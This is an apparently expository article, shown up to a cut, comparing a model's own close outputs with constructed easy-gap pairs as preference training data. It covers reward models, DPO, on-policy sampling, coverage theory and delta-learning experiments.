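# Close comparisons of a model's own outputs versus constructed easy pairs as preference training data

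## How preference pairs are made and what they train

A preference pair is a training example for a language model that consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label that marks one answer as better. The answer marked better is the chosen answer, the other is the rejected answer, and the difference in quality between them is the gap. Developers use these pairs late in training. A model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Training on preference pairs then pushes the model towards the better answers among the many it can already give.

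Developers ask people to compare outputs rather than score them because people find it hard to score consistently. In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), people asked for absolute scores struggled to make consistent fine distinctions, and tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

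Developers can sample both answers in a pair from the model they are training. These answers are often about equally good, so labeling them takes time and the labels are often wrong. Developers can instead make one answer plainly worse, so that labeling is quick and the labels are mostly right. Researchers disagree about which kind of pair trains the better model, and much of their disagreement is about how training uses the labels.

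### From a label to a loss

Most methods rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952 about how preferences arise. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a number that stands for its quality. The chance that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

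OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the difference in reward between two answers, A and B, as the log odds that a labeller will prefer A to B. If the rewards are equal, the labeller picks A half the time. If A's reward is one point higher, the labeller picks A 73% of the time, and if it is three points higher, 95%.

Under this model, the smaller the gap between two answers' scores, the more often labellers disagree, so labels on close pairs (pairs with a small gap) are noisy even when the labellers are careful. The model uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt doesn't change its predictions. A set of pairs can therefore rank answers without showing whether any of them is good.

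A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Writing $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, its loss on a pair (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

This loss gets smaller as the reward model scores the chosen answer further above the rejected one. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen answer is three points ahead, and 3.05 when it is three points behind. Training on a pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore changes the model very little.

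The reward model then replaces the labellers. The language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model being trained is the policy, written $\pi$, which is a distribution over possible answers to a prompt. A penalty, weighted by a number $\beta$, keeps the policy close to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model it started from. Without the penalty, the policy could drift to answers for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

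Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the same goal, high reward minus the penalty, and used the fact that the best policy for any given reward has a known form:

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

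$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss rewards the policy for raising the probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Each update pushes the probabilities in these directions, with more force when the policy's implied ranking of the two answers is wrong. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, doubling the chosen answer's probability and halving the rejected one's moves the policy's implied preference for the chosen answer only from 50% to about 53.5%, so the loss still rewards widening the gap.

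Neither the standard reward-model loss nor the DPO loss includes how much better the chosen answer is. At the first step of DPO, the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has the same loss and the same weight, whether the rejected answer is slightly clumsy or complete nonsense. Developers can add the size of the gap to the loss, as Meta's team did in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators rated each preference on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure", and the reward-model loss used a wider margin for stronger ratings. The larger of two margin settings changed accuracy only modestly, from 79.1% to 80.7% on the "significantly better" test pairs and from 54.5% to 54.3% on the "negligibly better" pairs.

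### Where the answers come from, and how far apart they are

An answer is on-policy if it comes from the model being trained or a recent checkpoint (a saved copy) of it, and off-policy otherwise. Off-policy pairs are easier to get because developers can download them. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists collections ranging from 20,000 human-rated comparisons in WebGPT to about a million AI-generated preferences in Open-Hermes-Preferences.

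This is a separate matter from the gap, though people often run the two together. Take an invented prompt: "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" (The starch in bread recrystallises faster at fridge temperatures. Drying out is not the main cause.) All four combinations are possible:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **On-policy** | Two ordinary samples from the policy. Both explain the starch; one adds that toasting partly undoes the change, the other that freezing the loaf avoids it. | The best and the worst of 50 samples from the policy. The best explains the starch and suggests freezing; the worst blames dry air and recommends a damp cloth. |
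| **Off-policy** | Two strong outside models of equal quality. Both are right; one answers in a paragraph, the other in a short list. | A large outside model against a small one. The large model explains the starch; the small one claims that the cold kills the yeast. |

People confuse "on-policy" with "close" because two random samples from one model usually resemble each other. They also confuse "off-policy" with "easy" because many well-known off-policy datasets mix outputs from strong and weak models.

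On-policy pairs, which are sampled from the model being trained, are not always close in quality, and their gap can be larger than that of pairs built from other models' answers. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) built several datasets from the same 60,000 prompts and used one reward model to estimate the average gap between chosen and rejected answers in each. Pairing the best and worst of five samples from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model they were going to train, gave an average gap of 0.028 on the reward model's scale. Pairing an answer from Gemma-2-9B with one from Mistral-7B, and always marking the Gemma answer as chosen because Gemma is the stronger model, gave 0.010, so the on-policy gap was nearly three times as large. This is partly because the same reward model both picked the best and worst samples and measured the gap, and partly because the two outside models are fairly similar in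 strength. Pairing a 70-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter one might well reverse the order.

Some pairs consist only partly of a model's own outputs. When collecting preference data on images for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta let annotators correct mistakes in the chosen answer, so the corrected answer was no longer exactly what a model had produced. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a setting in which the chosen answers are fixed and of high quality while the policy keeps generating new rejected ones, so only the rejected answers are on-policy.

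Preference pairs become off-policy as training proceeds. In the standard DPO recipe, both answers come from the reference model, which is the same as the policy when training starts, but each update moves the policy further from that model. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish this gradual shift from the initial shift that occurs when a different model wrote the answers. Sampling answers from the starting model prevents the initial shift but not the gradual one.

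### Ways to construct a gap

A constructed pair is built so that one answer should be worse than the other. The four common ways to build one differ mainly in how the label arises.

The simplest way to construct a pair is to take one answer from a larger or stronger model and the other from a smaller or weaker one. The label follows from the models' ranking, perhaps on a public leaderboard, so nobody has to read the answers. These labels are right on average but wrong on some prompts. In Huang and Goyal's Gemma–Mistral data, the reward model scored the Gemma answer higher in only about 70% of pairs, contradicting the fixed label in the rest, though this doesn't show which was right. A wider gap in strength between the models should make such disagreements less common, and the argument for weak-model pairs depends on this.

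Developers can also draw many answers from one model, score them all, and pair the best with the worst, so that the scorer determines which answer is labeled as preferred. In *OffSeeker* (2026), a paper on research agents, the researchers had their SFT model attempt each task several times. They paired each of the two highest-scoring attempts with each of the two lowest-scoring ones and dropped pairs with tied scores, which left about 21,000 pairs. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) pairs only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers for each prompt, and discards the pair if their lengths differ by more than 100 words. This kind of filter is useful because picking extremes also selects for whatever the scorer overrates. If the scorer overrates long answers, the pairs will train the model to write longer ones.

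Deliberate corruption makes a pair from a single good answer by damaging a copy of it, for example by changing a date or deleting a step in a calculation. The original is certain to be the better answer as long as the edit really made the copy worse. For some of the Llama 3 image data, Meta's team used answers from the supervised fine-tuning set as the chosen ones and edited versions of them as the rejected ones. The two answers in such a pair can differ greatly in quality while being almost identical in wording, which is hard to achieve with either of the previous methods.

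In the last method, a developer asks one model to answer accurately and completely, then asks it to answer carelessly or to include a common misconception. The developer removes these instructions and keeps the two answers. The label comes from the instruction, so it is unreliable when the model ignores the instruction or follows it badly. In the bread example, a model told to be careless might still get the starch right.

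All four methods save the cost of having a person judge each pair. Only the best-against-worst method involves judging the particular answers, and another model usually does that.

### Two things people mean by "on-policy"

People confuse "on-policy" with gap size, and they also use the term for two different training procedures. Some of the arguments over close pairs depend on which procedure a researcher means.

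In one procedure, developers collect preference pairs once, fit a reward model to them, and freeze it. The policy then generates new answers throughout training, and the frozen reward model scores them. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, contrast PPO with DPO. Both methods start from pairs in the same format, but PPO trains on newly generated answers, while DPO trains on the fixed set. No person looks at the new answers, so Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, class such methods as a form of offline reinforcement learning, even though the sampling is on-policy.

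The other procedure uses fresh samples and fresh labels. In an early example, Ziegler and colleagues kept sending the policy's latest outputs to human labellers during training and retrained the reward model 19 times. They compared the results with policies trained against a reward model fitted only to the original model's outputs. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy with fresh labels 71% of the time. On continuing a story in a given style, with 5,000 labels either way, there was no real difference (50% to 50% for positive sentiment, 52% to 48% for vivid description). Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks may need very little data. Meta's team later did something similar for Llama 2 on a far larger scale, with 14 weekly batches and more than 1.4 million comparisons in total, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the policy starts producing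 answers unlike those it was fitted to.

Papers do not always distinguish the two procedures. In a table of methods, Guo and colleagues list some that use a reward model as having both on-policy generation and "online feedback", but they note in the caption that the reward model has had no feedback on the new policy's answers. In their own method, a large language model compares two fresh samples at every training step. Each pair gets a new label, but always from the same judge, so the method falls somewhere between using a frozen reward model and using human labellers.

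If a policy improves when it trains on its own fresh samples, scored by a frozen reward model, that is evidence that fresh sampling helps. It doesn't show that anyone needs to label close pairs from the current policy, because the reward model could have learned from old pairs or easy ones.

### Better models, harder labels

Labels on a policy's own outputs get harder to collect as the policy improves. As better versions of Llama 2-Chat supplied the answers, Meta's team saw the share of pairs rated "negligibly better / unsure" rise sharply from batch to batch, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. The team attributed this to annotators having to choose between two answers of equally high quality.

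People already disagreed considerably when comparing outputs from much weaker models. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time when picking the best of four outputs on sentiment and summarization tasks, where guessing would give 25%. Their hired labellers agreed with them less often, 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. The researchers attributed part of the disagreement to pairs of similar outputs from a single policy, which often have no clear right answer.

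More capable models also make comparison harder, because their answers are longer and take expertise to check. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), by researchers at Cambridge and Apple, identifies long factual answers, advanced code and mathematics as areas where both people and AI judges struggle to make good comparisons. Giving an AI judge tools to check answers helped in many of the paper's tests, but not all.

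Reward models also have trouble with close pairs. The final Llama 2 helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in its test set but only 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones, where chance is 50%. A developer with a strong policy can pay for more labels, and more expert ones, on close pairs, or can construct pairs that cost almost nothing to label and hope that what the model learns from them carries over to close pairs.

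## The case for comparing the current model's own close outputs

Preference training mostly shifts probability among answers a policy can already give, so it needs labels that rank those answers against one another. For a strong policy, this mostly means comparing close outputs, because most of its answers to a prompt are similar in quality. The policy also changes during training, so pairs from an earlier version gradually stop resembling its current answers.

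### Why small differences between likely answers matter

The formula for the best policy under a given reward, from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, also gives the odds between any two answers A and B:

$$\frac{\pi(A|x)}{\pi(B|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B|x)}\, e^{(r(x,A)-r(x,B))/\beta}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's. A labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks A only 52.5% of the time, so a single label is very weak evidence. Yet the best policy's odds of giving A over B are 2.7 times the reference model's. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the best policy gives A in 73% of the cases where it gives either. With a reward difference of 0.3, the labeller picks A 57% of the time, and the best policy's odds are 20 times the reference model's. Full optimization therefore magnifies differences that labellers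 can barely detect. A reward model that misranks two such answers pushes the policy just as strongly towards the worse one.

A large difference in quality between two answers matters less when the policy rarely gives the worse one. For example, a strong policy will almost never say that bread goes stale faster in the fridge because the cold kills the yeast. If it makes this mistake once in a million answers, training on a pair that corrects it improves one answer in a million, unless the training also improves the policy's other answers.

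Tajwar and colleagues derived a similar result for single training steps. They considered a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. An update of the kind that on-policy reinforcement learning makes changes an answer's probability by

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \eta\,\pi_t(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_t(y)} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi^*)\right] + \text{constant}$$

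Here $\pi_t$ is the policy at step $t$, $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\eta$ is the step size. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are by averaging the log of the ratio of their probabilities (first over second) over answers sampled from the first. Because of the factor $\pi_t(y)$, the update makes almost no correction specific to answers that the policy rarely gives. But in a real network, changing the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of similar ones, so an answer that the policy would never give can still be useful in training. A large part of the dispute over constructed pairs is about how useful such answers can be.

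Old pairs also become less useful as the policy changes. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a preference model, which predicts the better of two answers, on a fixed set of pairs. They then tested it on pairs that a policy produced at successive points in its training. The model became less accurate as the policy's answers grew less similar to those in the original pairs.

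The obvious remedy is to keep collecting labels. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated their preference models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback, and reported that this efficiently improved their datasets and models. Their collection was fully on-policy, because every round used new samples and new human labels. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of these methods, calls repeated collection effective but expensive and slow. It also doesn't always help, as Ziegler and colleagues found on their style tasks.

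### When fresh samples help

Much of the recent case for on-policy data rests on experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, who asked when fresh samples help and when a fixed set of pairs is enough. They expected this to depend on how often the reference model already gives the highest-reward answers. If it gives them often, the policy doesn't need to change much, and old samples should be good enough. Otherwise the policy has to change a lot, and fresh samples can reflect its current outputs as it changes. They also varied how much the answers in the preference data overlapped with those of the reference model.

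Their simplest problem was a bandit, a task in which each answer earns a reward and has no further consequences. An answer was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the researchers used the exact reward function, so reward-model errors could not affect the results. They kept the total amount of data fixed and varied how often they drew new samples. Frequent small batches from recent versions of the policy worked better than infrequent large ones. But samples from older versions did much less harm when the reference model already favoured the best answers.

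They next trained language models on artificial preferences about length, this time with a reward model fitted to preference pairs. In one task, shorter answers were always better, so the ideal answer was empty, and the reference model rarely produced anything like it. In another, the ideal was the average length in the dataset, which the reference model often produced. In the hardest task, shorter was again better, but they cut most answers in the preference data very short, so those answers barely overlapped with the reference model's own. PPO always updated on 64 answers at a time, but they sampled those answers in batches of 64 to 256. With bigger batches, more updates used answers from an outdated policy, which slowed learning in both tasks that rewarded short answers but had little effect in the one that rewarded average length.

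The most realistic test used a 1.4-billion-parameter model and prompts from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. The researchers sampled two answers per prompt, and a separate "gold" reward model stood in for human labellers. Fresher samples again led to higher gold rewards with two algorithms. Tajwar and colleagues expect real preference training to resemble the hard cases, because preference labels tend to favour answers much longer than people typically write.

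They also studied the negative gradient, their term for the part of an update that lowers the probability of bad answers. DPO has one because it pushes down the rejected answer, unlike methods that only imitate chosen answers. In both short-answer tasks and in the two realistic datasets, DPO on fixed pairs did better than imitating the chosen answers. The researchers then combined the negative gradient with sampling from the current policy. They sampled several answers, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO with a higher-ranked answer as chosen and a lower-ranked one as rejected. The table gives their results for the bandit with rare best answers and for the two short-answer tasks. IPO is a close relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of always widening it.

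| Method | Bandit: reward (higher is better) | Short answers: final length (lower is better) | Short answers, skewed data: final length (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or IPO, fixed pairs | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| PPO, fresh samples | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| Imitation weighted by reward, fresh samples | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| DPO or IPO, fresh samples | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

DPO or IPO on fresh samples came first or joint first every time. But fresh samples didn't always produce a good result. With the ordinary short-answer data, DPO on fixed pairs reached the same length as DPO on fresh samples, though it took 1.3 hours instead of 0.4. PPO, which also uses fresh samples, ended far behind both. The result of 11.8 for fixed pairs on the skewed data is also very uncertain, with an apparent standard deviation of 14.0.

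This evidence supports on-policy sampling more directly than it supports human labels on close pairs. In every language-model experiment with fresh samples, a reward model trained on previously collected pairs scored the samples. The paper's title recommends "suboptimal, on-policy data", but "suboptimal" means that the answers needn't be good, not that the two answers in a pair should be nearly equal.

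Two of the paper's findings are evidence against relying on close pairs alone. When the researchers ran DPO on AlpacaFarm pairs, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell, and the freed probability went to other answers. When they used a 7-billion-parameter model and UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from many models, the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model and to UltraFeedback's more distinct pairs, such as a GPT-4 answer against a GPT-3.5 one. Because both changed at once, we can't tell from this comparison how much the distinctness of the pairs contributed.

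They also conclude that on-policy sampling needs preference data with broader coverage than the reference policy provides. This makes sense if a frozen reward model scores the answers, because it will have to score some that the policy doesn't give yet. A developer who followed this advice would label a wide variety of answers, including some from other sources, rather than only pairs of ordinary samples from the current policy.

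### The same preferences, with and without fresh samples

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training under tighter control. They relabeled four public preference datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, using an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model in place of human raters. Both methods started from these labels. Offline training applied the IPO loss directly to the relabeled pairs. For online training, the team fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, then sampled two answers at a time from the current policy and used the smaller model to choose the better one. This tests "on-policy" training in the sense that a frozen model scores fresh samples.

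The researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, so that neither method could gain simply by moving further from it. Online training generally did better at a given distance and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The margin was wide on summarization and helpfulness and smaller on the other two. Both methods eventually over-optimized, and their policies scored worse under the golden model beyond some distance. The advantage of online training narrowed with policies of up to 11 billion parameters but didn't disappear.

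To test whether online training does better only because it sees more varied answers, Tang and colleagues saved every labeled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs into random order, and trained a new policy on them. The new policy saw the same answers and labels as the online one, yet on most datasets it did little better than a policy trained on the original pairs. On the chat dataset it came much closer to the online result. Light shuffling, which left most pairs near their original place in the sequence, did no harm. Since the shuffled data lacked only the match between each pair and the current policy, this is good evidence that pairs become less useful as the policy changes.

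The result depends on the loss. When the team replaced IPO with plain imitation of the winning answers, training on shuffled data roughly matched online training. So the order of the pairs seems to matter mainly for methods that also make rejected answers less likely.

A further experiment compares kinds of pair under equally good labels. Tang and colleagues built several fixed datasets from the same prompts, and the golden model labeled all of them directly:

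- The original pairs. The SFT policy had trained on both answers in each pair, so these resemble two samples from the starting policy.
- An SFT answer against one from an online policy after 800 training steps.
- An answer from the 800-step policy against one from the policy after 4,000 steps.
- Two answers from the 4,000-step policy.

The SFT policy was trained on each dataset. Pairs of answers from the 4,000-step policy, by far the strongest, improved it only slightly. Pairing 800-step answers with 4,000-step answers increased the contrast but didn't help. Pairs with at least one SFT answer worked better. Among those, neither the original pairs nor the higher-contrast pairs of SFT and 800-step answers were consistently better across datasets.

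Using answers the policy was likely to give helped, but a small gap did not consistently help and a large gap did not consistently hurt. This supports using the model's own outputs but leaves open whether the pairs should be close. The experiment also doesn't test the noise and extra cost that make close pairs unattractive with human labellers, because the golden model labels them without either.

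Another measurement by Tang and colleagues suggests how much a policy could still gain from rankings of its own answers. A policy trained with DPO or IPO implies a reward for every answer, and the best possible policy's implied rewards would rank its own samples correctly. None of their policies ranked its own samples significantly better than chance, even after online training.

### What a fixed set of pairs leaves open

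Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, offer a mathematical reason for the difference. Their analysis is about coverage, which is how well the preference data represent the answers a policy might give. Assuming that the labeled answers come from the reference model, they measure coverage by the largest ratio $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ across answers. If a policy often gives an answer that the reference model almost never gives, the ratio is very large and the data cover that policy poorly.

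They prove that DPO can guarantee a good result only if this ratio is bounded for every possible policy, a condition they call global coverage. Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

Suppose there are three possible answers and the reference model gives only the first two, so the third never appears in the data. DPO learns the rewards of the first two almost perfectly but sets each of them 0.01 too low. With $\beta = 0.1$, this error multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905. Probabilities have to sum to one, so the remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer. The KL divergence from the reference model is now infinite, but DPO doesn't penalize it because it applies the KL penalty only through the answers in its dataset. An online method samples from the current policy, so it would sample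 the third answer and apply the penalty.

The size of the possible loss also depends on coverage. In both of their guarantees, the shortfall from the best policy grows in proportion to

$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers and $C$ is the limit on the ratio. For reinforcement learning, $C$ covers only nearby policies, so it is never larger than for DPO and can be much smaller. It can still grow exponentially as the policy moves away from the reference model. This gives the case for repeated labeling some theoretical support: labels on the current policy's answers would bring the ratio back to about one. Song and colleagues don't prove anything about that procedure, however, and leave methods that add new labels to future work. Their theorems concern fresh samples with a frozen reward model.

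Their algorithm, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), runs ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset and uses unlabeled answers sampled from the current policy only to measure and penalize the policy's distance from the reference model. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The KL divergence from the reference model fell by 40% and 29%, respectively. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.4% to 30.7%.

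Part of the benefit of on-policy data therefore comes from detecting when the policy has drifted from the reference model, which doesn't require knowing which answer is better. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on the summaries, so this isn't the whole benefit.

### The objection that fresh samples add no information

When a frozen reward model scores fresh samples, training gains no new information about people's preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous paper under review for ICLR 2026, builds its argument on this point. The reward model's information comes only from the preference pairs and the base model, and offline training has access to both. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing data can't add information about its source. Fitting a reward model can lose some of the information in the labels, and sampling from the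 policy can't restore it.

The paper also proves that, under idealized conditions, online and offline training end with the same policy. Every policy implies a reward function, made up of its log-probabilities for whole answers. The proof assumes that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions, and that training always finds the best fit. Online training then finds the reward function that best explains the labels and converts it into a policy, while offline training searches directly for the policy whose implied reward best explains the same labels. They reach the same policy because both search the same set of functions for the same target. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the policy network be able to represent the ideal solutions.

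Actual training runs don't behave this way. The paper compares online and offline DPO on Reddit summaries, with the same loss, settings, starting model and human preference data. For the online version, the researchers drew 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and paired the top one with the bottom one. GPT-4o judged the results against summaries written by people. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, offline DPO won 49.7% of comparisons, and a second pass over the data raised this to 52.2%. One round of online DPO from the same SFT model won 56.1%, and one starting from the offline DPO policy won 59.3%. These gains came from on-policy pairs with the widest reward gap among 25 samples, so they are not evidence for close pairs.

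The paper's explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one, so a network can learn a good reward model from fewer labels than it would need to learn a good policy directly. Given a fairly simple reward model, reinforcement learning only has to search the policies that are best for some simple reward. This is a much smaller set than all possible policies, which offline training has to search with the same limited data. On this account, fresh sampling is a practical way to use the preference information already in the data, and adds none of its own. Tang and colleagues' results fit this account, since their preference models picked the better answer more accurately than offline policies of the same size.

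Several experiments support the explanation. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter policy generated several summaries and a reward model chose the best. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model did about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter one, which suggests that judging summaries takes less capacity than writing them. Online DPO's advantage also nearly vanished on tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. For two-word summaries, it raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another task, the reward was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, so a perfect judge would have to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. Online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO scored 0.354.

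But coverage could also explain the two-word result. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed set of pairs covers them better, and Song and colleagues' theory would also predict a smaller advantage. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* accepts that coverage plays a part but argues that it can't be the whole explanation, partly because its online and offline runs used the same form of penalty and still differed.

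The objection doesn't apply to new labels, such as those Bai and colleagues collected weekly, because a person who compares two of the current model's outputs adds information that wasn't in the old data. However, the experiments with frozen reward models don't show which pairs a developer should label.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers sampled new pairs only from the 1.4-billion-parameter SFT model and had GPT-4o pick the winners. Offline DPO on these pairs won 56.8% of comparisons, against 49.7% with the original human-labeled pairs, which came from many policies. The gain may come from using on-policy pairs, but GPT-4o also judged the comparisons, so training on its labels may have taught the model GPT-4o's preferences.

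The team then fitted a reward model to GPT-4o's labels, used it to rank new samples from the improved DPO policy, and trained that policy further. The win rate rose to 65.2% without any new GPT-4o labels, so a reward model trained on the old policy's pairs was still useful for the improved one. The team didn't have GPT-4o label the improved policy's samples directly, which would have shown how much new labels help beyond new samples alone. The policy was also small and weak by current standards.

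## The case for pairs constructed with an obvious gap

Pairs with an obvious gap are easy to label, but they help only if the policy can learn from the difference between two answers that it would rarely give and that may both be worse than its own. The case for constructed pairs is that it can, so a pair can be useful even if neither answer is good, as long as it shows which direction is better.

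Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) make this case most fully in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, where "delta" means the gap. They hypothesize that for some naturally occurring pairs, the chosen answer is no better than what the model can already write, so imitating it doesn't help, yet preference training on the pair lifts the model above the level of that answer.

The rejected answer makes this possible. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer pulls the student towards everything in it, including its faults. DPO also pushes the student away from the rejected answer, which roughly cancels the pull towards whatever the two answers have in common. The student then learns mainly from the difference between them.

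Two papers from 2024 anticipated the idea. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, by D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, argued that preference data teach better when the two answers contrast clearly, and proposed making such pairs by revising an answer. *Varying Shades of Wrong*, by Yao, Ding and colleagues, reported that training models on pairs in which both answers were wrong but one was closer to the truth led to gains on some tasks. Geng and colleagues turned these ideas into a general claim and tested it.

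### A gap that can be counted

In their simplest test, Geng and colleagues used the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, wrote 5.9 bold sections on average when a prompt asked for some. The researchers collected answers with specific numbers of sections and trained the model on them in several ways.

| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Sections after training |
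|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 sections | | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 sections | | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 sections | | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three sections made it write fewer sections, because three is below its starting average. Training it to prefer answers with three sections over answers with two made it write far more. Reversing the preference had the opposite effect, and pairs with equal numbers of sections had almost no effect, so the direction of the gap caused the change.

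The trained model's answers had many more sections, but they failed readers because nearly every word was in bold. The pairs showed the model which direction to change in but not how far, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin widens. Correctness is fairly safe to push this way, because an answer can't be too correct. But an answer can be too long, too detailed or too confident, and a strong model's answers often differ from a weak model's in these ways too.

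### From headings to general ability

Geng and colleagues next tested whether gaps in general quality work in the same way. They took UltraFeedback and removed every answer from a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes. The remaining answers came from models such as Vicuna-33B and Llama-2-70B-Chat, all rated below the two newer Llama models they planned to train.

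In a second experiment, the student had no answers better than its own to imitate. The student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the same 50,000 prompts. The 8B model's answer was always the chosen one and the 3B model's the rejected one, although the 3B model's must sometimes have been better. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and instruction following.

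| Student | Pairs | Before | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Filtered UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Filtered UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Own answers over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

Imitation hurt in all three cases and preference training helped. Reversing the labels in the second experiment lowered the average to 63.2, so DPO alone doesn't explain the gain. But the gains for the 8B model were small. Its best improvement from its own answers was on following precise instructions, from 78.2 to 80.0, while its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 72.7 to 71.4.

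### Replacing the judge with a size rule

Much larger gains came from a full post-training run. Tülu 3 is a family of open models built on Meta's Llama 3 base models. Its developers gave about 271,000 prompts to a pool of models, including some with more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the answers, and the developers used the best answer to each prompt as the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer as the rejected one. Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's labels cost about $10,000.

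The experiment kept the original prompts and student model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but removed the large models and the judge. One small model wrote all the chosen answers and the next smaller model in its family wrote all the rejected ones, so model size alone determined the label. With a 3B model writing the chosen answers, generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average over 11 benchmarks |
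|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
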